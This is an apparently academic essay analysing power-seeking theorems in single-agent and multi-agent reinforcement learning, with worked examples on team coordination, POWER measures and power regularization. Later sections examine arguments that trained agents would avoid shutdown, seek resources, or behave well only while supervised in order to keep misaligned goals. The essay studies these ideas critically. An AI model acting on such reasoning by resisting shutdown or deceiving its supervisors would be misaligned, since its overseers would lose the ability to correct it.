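In the stay/x/y game, a team has the additional obstacle that it doesn't discover what x is worth until both agents try it at the same time, even if each has tried it many times alone. If each agent independently tries x in 1% of episodes, both try it together in one episode in 10,000.

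### Three ways to train a team

Most trained teams learn by gradual adjustment instead of exact search. In independent learning, each agent adjusts its own policy and treats the others as part of the environment. In centralized training with decentralized execution, one training process uses every agent's data to adjust all the policies, and each agent later acts on its local history. Designers can also train several language-model agents jointly, either with separate weights or with one model that plays every role.

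Centralized training need not behave like the planner in the theorem. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues runs offline and in one place, with a simulator that can report states, rewards and all the agents' observations. But it starts from a random joint policy and improves one agent at a time until no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, so it ends at a Nash equilibrium. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) describes similar limits in two earlier methods for infinite-horizon problems. One improves controllers of a fixed size but guarantees only a local optimum. The other finds the best deterministic controllers of a given size but needs a lot of time and memory.

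A simplified game shows what adjusting all the agents at once can achieve. Each agent chooses only between staying and x. Staying together is worth 5, choosing x together is worth 10, and a mismatch is worth 0. If the agents choose x with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected reward is

5(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + 10p₁p₂.

The derivative of this with respect to p₁ is 15p₂ − 5, which is positive only if p₂ is above 1/3. If both probabilities start at 0.1, gradient ascent with small steps lowers them, and the team settles on staying. If both start at 0.4, the team settles on x.

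An independent learner that adjusts p₁ to increase the shared reward follows the same slope as a central trainer that adjusts both probabilities. The central trainer may estimate the slope more accurately, but if the slope is downward, this doesn't help the team cross the valley of lower reward.

Using one model for both agents doesn't help here either. If both agents choose x with the same probability p, the slope is 30p − 10, and the threshold is again 1/3. A single update now changes both agents, but each still makes its random choice separately during training, so if the model rarely chooses x, then when one agent chooses it, the other usually doesn't.

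The threshold disappears if the agents' random choices are linked. Suppose that before each training episode, one model writes a plan that both agents read and follow. The plan is "choose x" with probability q and "stay" otherwise. The expected reward is 5(1 − q) + 10q = 5 + 5q, which always rises with q. The model can learn that "choose x" is the better plan as long as training sometimes samples it.

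| Training method | Joint behaviour it tries | Result if x starts with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | Separate random choices | Both stay |
| Centralized training of separate policies | Separate random choices | Both stay |
| One language model in both roles | Separate random choices | Both stay |
| Language-model agents with a shared plan | The same random choice for both | Both choose x |

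The shared plan is closest to a joint optimizer because training compares complete joint policies. Centralized training can also compare them if it samples whole joint policies, for example by keeping several complete teams and selecting the best. Independent learners are furthest from a joint optimizer because no common process coordinates their experiments.

These results assume exact slopes and very small steps. In practice, noise can carry a team over the threshold, and large simultaneous steps can keep agents from coordinating. In the original stay/x/y game, suppose one agent is at x and the other at y, so they get d, although outcomes x and y are both better. If each agent switches to match the other simultaneously, they swap places and still get d. They can repeat this indefinitely, whereas agents that took turns would match after one move.

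High scores on standard test problems are not good evidence that a training method can escape a poor convention, because some of these problems demand little coordination. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) presents a planning method whose time and memory use grow polynomially with the size of each agent's state, observation, action and memory spaces. The paper finds that agents can use simple reactive policies with no explicit memory in two large benchmarks, Cooperative Box Pushing and Mars Rovers, which in that sense are easier than the much smaller tiger problem.

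*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) likewise cautions that NEXP-completeness doesn't imply that any particular benchmark is difficult. It measures how much tasks, including maps from two versions of the StarCraft benchmark SMAC, depend on partial observability and decentralized coordination. These measurements can show whether the joint policy that training converged to relies on coordination. To test retargetability, an experimenter would also have to change the rewards, continue training from the old convention and record whether the team abandons it.

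## The power of a team and the power of its members

The theorem for joint policies is about what a team can do when a planner adjusts every member's policy, but a single member can adjust only its own. A joint action can therefore give the team more options while leaving each member with fewer options when acting alone.

Team POWER is the POWER of an occupancy state, as defined earlier: the value of the best joint policy, averaged over reward functions. For member POWER, we fix the policies of all the other agents and let only agent i choose:

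POWERᵢ(σ, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[max over πᵢ of Σ σ(s, H)(V(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ, s, H) − R(s))]

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' fixed policies, and πᵢ can depend only on agent i's own local history. Member POWER can't exceed team POWER, because agent i's best policy and the others' fixed policies together form a joint policy that the planner could have chosen.

### Sums and pairs

The following example is not from the literature. A team of two first chooses between joint actions P and Q. After P, each agent picks 0, 1 or 2, and the sum of their picks modulo 3 determines the outcome. After Q, each agent picks 0 or 1, and each of the four pairs leads to its own outcome. All seven outcomes are different, and each begins at the next step and lasts forever, so POWER is the expected reward of the best reachable outcome.

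The team can reach three outcomes after P and four after Q. If the teammate's pick after P is fixed at 2, a single member can still reach all three outcomes, since picking 0, 1 or 2 leaves remainders of 2, 0 and 1. After Q, a fixed pick by the teammate leaves the member only two outcomes.

If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n outcomes is worth n/(n + 1) on average. Team POWER therefore rises from 3/4 after P to 4/5 after Q, while each member's POWER falls from 3/4 to 2/3.

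A team that maximizes reward will usually choose Q. If the seven rewards are all different, the best one is among Q's four outcomes in 4/7 of the permutations, or 2,880 of 5,040. The theorem guarantees only half, because Q's four outcomes contain just one copy of the other three. The gap between the team's POWER and each member's can also be much larger. If ten agents each pick 0 or 1 and every combination has its own outcome, the team can reach 1,024 outcomes and has a POWER above 0.999, but each member's POWER is still 2/3.

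Choosing Q raises the team's average reward, which the members share, from 0.75 to 0.80, but each member loses the ability to change the outcome alone. This loss matters if, for example, a designer gives one agent a new goal and leaves the other's policy unchanged.

Other measures show the same pattern. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* considers one that does not involve rewards, which is the highest probability with which the agent can end up in a given set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. Another measure is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and what happens afterwards. When outcomes are predictable, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about.

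| Measure | Team after P | Team after Q | Member after P | Member after Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Average probability of reaching a set of outcomes | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1.58 | 2 | 1.58 | 1 |

Power doesn't give a complete ranking of an agent's options, so none of these measures can replace the theorem's count of reward functions. In this example, the measures for the team happen to agree with the count.

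The difference between a team's empowerment and its members' empowerment matters for training methods that reward empowerment. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) add an empowerment bonus to the team's ordinary reward. One version uses joint empowerment, the influence of all the agents' actions together on the next state, which they note is an upper bound on each agent's own empowerment. In the example, this bonus would favour Q even though each member's empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 1.

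A second version, transfer empowerment, measures how much one agent's action could influence another agent's next action. It is meant to keep agents responsive to each other, so that they don't rely on their partners always behaving as they did in training. van der Heiden and colleagues report that the bonuses led to higher rewards sooner and a higher success rate in three cooperative tasks. Their model is a Dec-POMDP, but they calculate empowerment from the global state, which is available only during centralized training. The bonus can therefore include influence that an agent could not deliberately use given only its own observations.

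### The teammate's policy matters

Member POWER depends on which policy we fix for the teammate. In the example, changing that policy can reverse the comparison between P and Q:

| What the teammate does | Member POWER after P | Member POWER after Q |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Picks at random | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Picks at random, but the member sees the pick first | 0.75 | 0.67 |
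| Plays its part in the best joint policy for each reward function | 0.75 | 0.80 |

If the teammate picks at random after P, all three outcomes are equally likely whatever the member does. After Q, the member can still choose between two pairs of outcomes, and the better pair has an average reward of 37/60, or about 0.62. The member now has more POWER after Q than after P.

A teammate that acts on a private observation has the same effect. Suppose only the teammate can see a signal that is equally likely to indicate 0, 1 or 2, and it follows that signal. The member can't predict the teammate's pick, even though the teammate isn't behaving randomly, so the member's POWER after P is 0.50. Showing the member the signal raises this to 0.75. Team POWER is 0.75 in both cases, because a planner can tell the teammate to ignore the signal.

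The last row of the table no longer holds the teammate's policy fixed across reward functions. If a planner adapts that policy to each reward function, the member has the teammate's full cooperation, and member POWER equals team POWER. A study that reports an agent's POWER in a shared-reward task therefore has to specify whether the other agents' policies change with the reward function.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) treat each agent's empowerment as the capacity of a channel from its own actions to its own future state, with the other agents' actions adding noise. A random teammate would reduce the member's empowerment after P from 1.58 bits to zero. After Q, the member's empowerment would remain at 1 bit, because its choice can still be inferred from the outcome. Its POWER after Q would fall from 0.67 to 0.62,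 because it can no longer select a particular outcome.

Shah and colleagues update each agent's strategy in turn until the strategies reach a Nash equilibrium. They compare agents that act to increase their own empowerment with agents that act to increase another's. Two agents joined by a tendon form a dominance hierarchy if one is stronger, and cooperate if their strengths are similar. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, those that increase their own empowerment split into two bands heading in opposite directions.

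Each of these agents has a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent tries to influence, but the agent chooses its actions using the joint state of the whole group. The measure therefore includes interference from other agents' actions, but not an agent's uncertainty about where the others are or what they have observed.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) bases a person's power on how likely they are to achieve each possible goal. Instead of fixing one policy for the other people, it averages this probability over the goals they might have and how they would behave in pursuing them. The result therefore depends on the assumed distribution of goals and behaviours.

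### Players with different goals

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner use Bayesian games to extend POWER to players whose goals may differ. Each player first receives a private type, which determines its reward as a function of everyone's actions. The players know the probability distribution of types but not one another's types. They then act simultaneously.

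A strategy maps a player's type to an action, possibly at random. If σ is the list of everyone's strategies and tᵢ is player i's type, then

POWER(i, σ) = E[max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)],

where fᵢ is the expected reward from action aᵢ when the other players follow their strategies, σ₋ᵢ. The outer average runs over player i's possible types. This is member POWER for a game with one simultaneous move, except that the others' goals can differ from player i's.

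Turner first considered defining power as the ability to achieve one's goals even when everyone else does their best to prevent it. The definition he and Stavrianos adopted measures what a player could achieve given what the others actually do. In a comment on the post, Adam Shimi pointed out that this creates the new problem of working out the others' strategies.

Their main result covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. The players' POWERs then add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that the best each player could get is at least as large as what it actually gets. Since the players' actual rewards add up to c, the sum of their POWERs can't be lower. The two totals are equal only if no player could do better by changing its strategy.

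In matching pennies, the players' POWERs can add up to more than c. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so c = 1. If both always show heads, the first player already gets 1 and the second could get 1 by switching to tails, so their POWERs add up to 2. If both toss their coins, neither can expect more than 1/2 from any strategy, so the total is 1.

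Total POWER is therefore highest when players make mistakes that others could exploit. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this seems to imply everyone is more powerful when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total. Turner defended the definition on the grounds that a player who makes fewer mistakes gives the others fewer chances to profit. A player's own POWER doesn't change when it plays better, since the formula already uses its best response.

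Stavrianos and Turner suspected but did not prove that when players have identical rewards, the sum of their POWERs equals the sum of their best-case POWERs. A player's best-case POWER is the POWER it would have if the others did exactly what it wanted. The sums are equal if the players follow the best joint policy for every reward function, but they can differ at other equilibria. In the stay/x/y game, for example, it is an equilibrium for both agents to always stay. With independent uniform utilities, each agent then has a POWER of 1/2, the average value of the default, although its best-case POWER is 3/4, so the POWERs sum to 1 instead of 3/2.

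The definition leaves out most of what local histories add. Each agent moves only once, so it can't observe anything and respond later. Stavrianos and Turner planned an extension to games with several steps. In addition, an agent's reward depends only on its own type and the agents' actions, so it can't depend on a fact that only a teammate has observed, such as the coin that agent 1 had to name and only agent 2 could see. Bayesian games in general allow such rewards, so the definition could be extended.

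### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured how one agent's POWER varies with another's in simulated grid worlds. Agent H represents a human, and agent A represents a powerful AI that learns much faster. Harris and Suo first trained H while A moved at random, then froze H's policy and trained A to respond to it optimally. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions.

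H's POWER is the average value that its frozen policy achieves once A has adapted. This differs from member POWER because H can't respond to A's new policy. A's POWER is the average value of its best response, so it corresponds to member POWER with a teammate whose policy varies with the sampled reward functions.

The study uses two correlations. The goal correlation compares the agents' reward functions and is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The POWER correlation compares the agents' POWER across all their joint positions. If it is negative, positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

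In a 3-by-3 grid, independent goals gave a POWER correlation of about −0.5. Harris and Suo then made the rewards identical in a growing share of the samples and left them independent in the rest. The POWER correlation rose to zero when the goal correlation reached about 0.2, and to 1 when all the rewards were identical.

For independent goals, they also tested a 7-by-7 maze with 31 open cells. If the agents can share a cell, there are 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions. If they can't, there are 930, and each agent can get in the other's way. The POWER correlations were:

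| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, forbidding overlap made the conflict weaker. Both agents lose options when they stand next to each other, so both have less POWER in those positions. For far-sighted agents, forbidding overlap made the conflict stronger because A could trap H in a dead-end corridor. A had its highest POWER when H was inside the corridor and A was two steps from blocking the exit. H's POWER was low in the same positions. This effect appeared fairly abruptly as γ increased beyond 0.9.

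Harris and Suo describe their conclusions as based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. Their results also depend on how they assign rewards. Each agent receives an independent random reward for every joint position, so whenever A moves, H faces a new set of rewards. If each agent's reward instead depended only on its own cell, and the agents could share cells, neither agent's position would affect the other's POWER, and the correlation across the 961 joint positions would be exactly zero. The negative correlations in the column where agents can share a cell therefore occur because each agent's reward also depends on the other's position.

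A team with a shared reward is at the top of their scale, with a goal correlation of 1. Both agents receive the same reward at every step, so they have the same POWER in every joint position, and the POWER correlation must be 1. The agents may still coordinate poorly, because freezing H's policy before training A is one round of improving them separately, which may not lead to the best joint policy.

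We can apply this procedure to the choice between P and Q. After Q, H learns to make the pick with the higher average reward, because A picks at random while H is training. A then chooses the better of the two remaining outcomes. H may rule out the best of the four outcomes when it is paired with a poor one, so both agents have a POWER of 47/60, or about 0.78, compared with a team POWER of 0.80. After P, both have 0.75. Both agents therefore gain from Q by this measure, whereas a member's POWER is lower after Q than after P if its teammate always makes the same pick.

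Both agents in the maze see the joint position at every step. If H acted on a private history, A couldn't fully predict H's actions, even with H's policy frozen. The POWER correlation would then partly reflect what A could infer about H's observations.

Conflicts can also arise when an agent tries to help. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), an assistant learns to increase one user's empowerment in a grid world that also contains a bystander. The assistant can move boxes, which may clear the user's way and block the bystander's. Yang and colleagues compare the bystander's empowerment with what it would be under a reference policy, such as an assistant that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments across experimental conditions. The share depended strongly on the assistant's objective, and more capable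 assistants didn't always cause more harm.

Here too, the calculation holds the other agents' policies fixed, because the user and the bystander do not learn to respond to the assistant. It also measures the bystander's influence from a known state. A bystander who couldn't see which route was blocked might have the same measured influence but be less able to use it.

### Limiting how much a teammate can spoil

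If one agent can change a team's outcome by itself, it can also ruin that outcome. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) train teams to limit this power. They define agent j's power over agent i as how much j could lower i's expected total reward by acting adversarially for one step. Each agent maximizes the sum over time of its task reward minus λ times the power others hold over it, so a larger λ puts more weight on safety from teammates.

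In a simple game, action X earns 3, but the other player can reduce that to 0. Action Y always earns 2. The regularized score is 3 − 3λ for X and 2 for Y, so Y is better when λ exceeds 1/3.

Q is better than P by the same measure. Suppose both agents play the best joint policy for a known reward function, with uniform rewards. After P, a teammate that deviates can replace the best outcome, worth 0.75 on average, with the worst, worth 0.25. After Q, it can replace the best outcome, worth 0.8 on average, with only one of the other three, worth 0.4 on average. The teammate's power in Li and Dennis's sense is therefore 0.5 after P and 0.4 after Q, so Q reduces the damage each member can do as well as the help it can give alone.

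Li and Dennis prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in which each agent makes the best trade-off between task reward and power. Nash's theorem doesn't apply directly because the penalty depends on the agents' strategies, so Li and Dennis construct another game in which an adversary occasionally controls one agent for one step, and show that its equilibria correspond to the ones they want. The penalty has to apply in every state, including those the team reaches only after a deviation. Otherwise, once an agent had failed, its teammates would have no reason to protect themselves from another failure.

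"The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning" tests two training methods. Sample-based power regularization (SBPR) occasionally makes a teammate act adversarially during training. Power regularization via intrinsic motivation (PRIM) calculates the teammate's power at every step and subtracts a penalty for that power from the reward.

The main test is a version of the cooking game Overcooked. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup has to contain a single ingredient. A shared pot is nearby, and each agent also has a private pot further away. The team can make nine soups if one agent uses the shared pot, but the other can spoil a soup there by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight. The results for λ = 0.25, averaged over five trials, were:

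| Training method | Task reward | Power over the first agent | Power over the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

PRIM more than halved the power over each agent but reduced the task reward by 10%. In a second version, mixing the ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000, and λ is 0.0001. Agents trained only on the task reward earned 104.7, but their average powers over each other were about 140,000 and 242,000. PRIM reduced these to 138 and 132, with a task reward of 94.2. SBPR earned 105.0 but left powers of about 297,000 and 78,000. At this λ, SBPR makes teammates act adversarially so rarely that the agents see few examples to learn from.

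These agents observe the full state, and calculating power from the state can exaggerate what a team member could do with its own observations. In the earlier example of two robots moving a table, the rewards are 10 for getting through the door, 0 for hitting the shut door and −10 for jamming. If both robots follow their cameras, the expected reward is 3.2. A hostile robot that sees only through its own camera does the most damage by pushing the opposite way, which lowers the expected reward to −5.2, so its power is 8.4. If it could see which door was open, it would push towards the shut one and lower the expected reward to −8, and its power would be 11.2.

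The way we calculate power can change which convention is preferred. If both robots always push left, the expected reward is 5, and a hostile robot can always cause a jam, so its power is 15 under either calculation. With λ = 0.35, this convention scores −0.25. Following the cameras scores 0.26 if we calculate power from local histories, but −0.72 if we calculate it from the full state. The robots should therefore follow their cameras in the first case and always push left in the second.

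The full-state calculation can also miss damage over several steps. In Li and Dennis's definition, everyone sees the state that results from the deviation and returns to their usual policies. Teammates with only local histories may not notice the deviation. They would then interpret later observations as if everyone had followed the plan, so a single hostile action could keep misleading them after the hostile agent had returned to its usual policy.

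## What a majority of reward functions says about a real system

Suppose a theorem shows that keeping options open is optimal for 99% of the permutations of a reward function. To conclude that a particular system will probably keep its options open, we need two more premises. The system has to act as if it were pursuing some goal over the listed outcomes, and the process that gave it that goal has to be about as likely to produce one permutation as another. The proofs establish neither. Turner and colleagues leave the step from optimal policies to learned ones to future work, and make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible.

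### Designers do not pick goals at random

The count gives every permutation equal weight, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, but designers choose rewards for a purpose. Someone who wants a robot to switch off at night will write a reward function that favours switching off, however many of its permutations favour staying on. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. He accepts that choosing a good reward function may be difficult, but says that claim needs its own argument.

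A defender can answer that the weights don't have to be exactly equal. Suppose B contains n copies of A, so each reward function that favours A has n partners of its own that favour B. If a reward function that favours A is never more than k times as likely as any of its partners, the odds of B over A are at least n/k to 1. This bound is an inference from the counting argument, not a published result. In Pac-Man, n is 2, so the majority can reverse if a designer is three times as likely to pick a reward function that favours death as to pick either of its partners. With the 64 copies in the four-pixel example, k would have to exceed 64 to reverse the majority.

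However, deliberate design can make k enormous. A designer who writes "switch off at midnight" may have had almost no chance of writing the same reward function with shutdown and some other state swapped. Dividing outcomes more finely to get a larger n doesn't help either. If a designer can't tell a thousand variants of an outcome apart, the variants will all get the same reward, and the permutations that would supply the extra copies have almost no weight.

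### Counting sheep

Thorstad uses this dependence on the list of outcomes to pose a dilemma. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do by staying active, and the theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

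For example, suppose an active agent can settle in any of four states, while shutdown is a single state. If the five rewards are all different, staying active is better for four-fifths of their permutations. If 16 dream states replace shutdown and the agent can settle in any of them, the best of the 20 states is a dream state in 16/20 of the permutations, again four-fifths.

Designers could easily make agents harmless if most of them would enter Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might instead see that the dream states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to how it would respond to shutdown.

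The better answer is to accept the second alternative and count only the outcomes that the agent's goals could plausibly distinguish. If those goals concern the world outside the computer, the 16 dream states count as one outcome, and staying active again has a four-to-one majority. But the argument then depends on an empirical claim about what trained agents value, which permutations can't establish.

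### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

An agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Thorstad gives the example of a person who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 permutations of these values, 18 make one of the crimes the best option. That majority gives us no reason to expect a crime. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the majority without making the person more dangerous.

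The majority is therefore informative only if the agent could easily have ended up with permuted values. Whether it could depends on design and training, which the 2021 model does not include. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad responds that this goes well beyond their theorems. Even if they are right, it would still be unclear which settings designers are likely to use.

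*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a defence that doesn't depend on counting reward functions. It argues that an agent with misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. The agent would earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goals that led it to seek them. Training could therefore favour power-seeking goals over others. But this argument assumes an agent that already has misaligned goals and understands that people are supervising it, so it needs separate evidence that training produces such agents.

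Thorstad doubts that capable systems will have such poor values. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it said it would not, on moral grounds. One conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power. The answer shows some understanding of morality, but Thorstad distinguishes understanding morality from being motivated by it.

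### From open options to lost control

An agent can keep its options open without trying to take control of anything. Thorstad points out that money helps with most goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. He says that to support the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the theorems would have to show that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

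The results on shutdown could help explain why people would struggle to stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but they don't show that an agent would try to. Thorstad adds, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people could even close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

An agent can also have power in the theorems' sense without anyone else losing anything. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. He expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

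The theorems can still support one premise of a longer argument. Turner and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be alarming, so a modest tendency could matter. But the orbit count alone doesn't give such a probability.

### Options that power cannot rank

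Tarsney assumes less about goals than that they are uniformly distributed. He requires only that the distribution treats all outcomes alike, gives every region of possible utility functions some probability, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that no ranking of all possible sets of options can predict which set such an agent is more likely to choose.

His proof compares two options in a case with four outcomes. *Eliminate* lets the agent rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. *Boost* lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each.

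| Utilities of the four outcomes | Eliminate | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers to pursue the one good outcome. Permuting the utilities makes no difference because both options treat all outcomes alike, so every arrangement in the first row favours eliminating and every arrangement in the second favours boosting. To predict the choice, we need to know something about how the agent values outcomes.

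Tarsney thinks prediction improves when an agent has a chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation can give a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries.

He leaves the calculation of exact probabilities to future work, but a simple case shows how much they depend on the chance of success. Suppose there are ten outcomes, with independent utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent can keep one of them for certain, or try to gain the power to choose any of the ten, which succeeds with probability s. Failure is worth 0. The probability that the agent prefers to try is 0.9s, which is 81% when s is 0.9 and 45% when s is 0.5.

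In a world with many competing powers, even the strongest individuals have little chance of absolute power, and seeking it can rule out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks his results may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in such a world. He also does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random draws.

### Goals that fit the training

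One way to answer the counting objection is to leave out goals that conflict with the agent's training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit the agent's behaviour. If someone later moves the coin, an agent whose goal is to reach the end runs past it.

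Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state where it can either shut down or continue. They assume that the agent can't return to any state it visited in training and that it never visited the shutdown state in training. Permuting the rewards of these unseen states leaves the rewards received in training unchanged, so the permuted goals are still training-compatible.

The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can reach and then revisit indefinitely. The shutdown reward counts only once, whereas the other reward can recur. If shutdown was optimal before the swap and the expected discounted number of visits to the other state is above 1, shutdown is no longer optimal afterwards. If n states exceed this threshold, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible permutations, counting ties.

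The number n depends on the discount rate. If the agent needs 30 steps to reach a state and then stays there, its discounted number of visits is about 0.47 when γ = 0.9, so the state doesn't count. When γ = 0.99, the number is about 75, so the state does count.

Besides a high discount rate, the theorem requires finite sets of states and actions and rewards that are never negative. The last condition matters because shutdown ends the stream of rewards. If every state had a reward of −1, the agent would receive −1 once if it shut down and −1 at every step if it continued, so it would shut down. Swapping rewards between states would not change this, because the rewards are all equal.

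Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks it uniformly at random from the goals that the training data don't rule out. *The Veto Variable* (2026) objects that their theorem replaces the idealization of optimality with that of training-compatibility. But the proof still assumes that the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned. The theorem would also no longer apply as stated if designers included shutdowns in training.

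### Turner's later view

Turner now rejects the view of training behind such results. He argues that rewards shape an agent's behaviour by changing its network, and that the agent need not learn to pursue reward or anything equivalent to it. *The Veto Variable* treats this as a reason to be cautious about inferring anything about trained policies from optimal ones.

In discussion with Krakovna, Turner gave the example of a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. Most reward functions that fit this training would not send the mouse towards either the cheese or the top right in a new maze, so one drawn at random from those that fit would be very unlikely to produce the network's actual behaviour. Before seeing the results, Turner correctly predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top right and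 search for cheese more strongly once there.

Krakovna replied that the theorem is meant to predict only a tendency that most compatible goals share, not which goal an agent will learn. This is a fair defence of the theorem's scope. But the maze is evidence that training heavily favours some compatible goals over others, and if so, a majority of the goals doesn't necessarily have most of the probability.

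Another participant pointed out that an agent can act consistently with a utility function without storing one in its network. Turner agreed that we can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour after the fact, but said this doesn't help predict behaviour.

He still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about agents that have internal utilities and plan with an internal model of the world. On this reading, the outcomes would be those the agent's model distinguishes, and the lotteries would be those the agent expects its plans to produce. The theorems would then be harder for an outside observer to apply, because the observer would have to know what the agent represents. For instance, an exit that exists in the building but not in the agent's model would not count as an option.

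### Whether a team has a goal

The remaining questions concern teams, and the answers below are inferences from the theorems, not claims that these authors make.

A Dec-POMDP gives the whole team one reward function by definition. In a real team, each member may have learned its own goal, and their joint behaviour may not fit any single one. Suppose three agents choose between outcomes by majority vote, with these utilities:

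| Agent | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The team prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, each by two votes to one. No utility function can rank the outcomes this way, although each agent's preferences are consistent.

Retargetability still applies to some of these teams, because its parameter can be the full list of the members' utility functions. Suppose a team chooses between *off*, x and y, and its voting rule treats all three alike. If we swap *off* with x in every member's utilities, x wins any vote that *off* would have won. The same holds for swapping *off* with y, so staying on is at least as likely as *off* for at least two-thirds of the joint permutations.

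This argument fails if the rule favours a default, as "switch off unless everyone agrees on something else" does. Even where it works, the count relies on changing every member's goal in the same way, so it is weak evidence about a team whose members learned their goals separately.

### When members learn different goals

In the stay/x/y game, suppose each agent has learned its own ranking of x, y and the default, all six rankings are equally likely, and each agent acts to get its favourite. Each then favours leaving the default with probability 2/3. But the team leaves it only if both favour x or both favour y, which has probability 1/9 + 1/9, or about 22%. If three agents all have to agree, the probability is about 7%.

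If the agents have identical goals with probability c and independent goals otherwise, the team leaves the default with probability 2/9 + 4c/9. This exceeds one half only when c is above 0.625. Below that, the team usually doesn't keep its options open, even though individual goals favour doing so by two to one.

Disagreement between agents doesn't necessarily make a team safer, because it leaves the default in place. If the team keeps running unless both agents choose to shut down, and each independently favours shutdown with probability 1/3, the team shuts down with probability only 1/9.

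Training on a shared reward doesn't guarantee that agents will learn the same goal. Suppose each of five robots independently has an even chance of learning to pursue the coin or the end of the level. They behave identically in training, but the probability that all five have the same goal is 1/16. Using one model for every robot would make agreement more likely.

Krakovna and Kramar's proof would also need a stronger condition for teams. It assumes a new state, but a team member acts on its local history, which may be identical to one from training. In that case it will do what it did in training, whatever the rewards of the unseen states are. If only one of two robots can tell that the situation is new, only that robot's behaviour can depend on those rewards, and avoiding shutdown may require both robots.

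### Local information and unranked options

Local information can also leave more options unranked, as in the coin-naming example, where the copy condition fails. Suppose four options lead to one, two, three and four possible products respectively, with no product in common. If the agent that presses the buttons knows how they work, it can get any product on offer for certain. An option with more products then contains a copy of any option with fewer, so the theorem ranks all six pairs.

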